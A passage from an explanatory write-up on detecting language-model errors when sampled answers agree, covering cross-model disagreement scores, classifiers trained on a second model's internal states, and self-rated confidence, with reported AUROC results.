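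On questions where all the sampled answers fall into a single group, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because every question gets the same score. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 on these questions, which is slightly better than chance, but computing it requires white-box access.

### Second opinions

A model that repeats an error gives no sign of it, but another model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. (Llama is the larger model, so it may simply have known more of the answers.)

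Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, build a black-box score on this idea. They start from U_Deg, the average dissimilarity among one model's own answers, and add a term for how much less those answers resemble other models' answers than they resemble each other:

total = U_Deg + (average similarity within the model − average similarity to other models)

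U_Deg is 1 minus the average similarity among a model's own answers. That similarity cancels out in the total, which is 1 minus the average similarity to the other models' answers. If one model answers "Corinth" every time and another answers "Olympia" every time, U_Deg is 0 for both, but the total is close to 1.

The score was tested on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two answers from each instead of ten from one to keep the number of samples the same. The average AUROC rose on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of responses with the lowest U_Deg, where a model's own answers disagree too little to reveal errors, wrong responses differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did.

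The method works best when a question has one right answer. Where many answers are acceptable, as in summarisation, the models' answers can differ without any being wrong. The method can also mislead when one model has learned something the others haven't, because its correct answer then looks like an outlier. And it misses errors that all the models share because they were trained on similar data.

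Tan and colleagues instead have the second model read the first model's answer, and train a classifier on the second model's internal states to predict whether the answer is wrong. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a classifier trained on Qwen's own states had an AUROC of 0.825, while one trained on Llama 3.1 70B's states had 0.874. The second model needs only the text of the answer, so an open model could check a closed one, given enough labelled examples to train the classifier.

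Asking the model to assess its own answer is the additional check that takes the least compute. P(true) did somewhat better than chance on self-consistent errors, so a model can sometimes give a low rating to an answer that it always produces. Stated confidence needs no token probabilities, and combining it with agreement worked well in some of Wang and Zhang's tests. But its value depends on the model and the question. In *Why Don't You Know?*, stated confidence had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.855 for GPT-4.1 on questions with one right answer, and only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its performance also fell more than that of any graph score when questions had several right answers, so adding it to Deg or EigV would help most with a strong model and a question that has a single answer.
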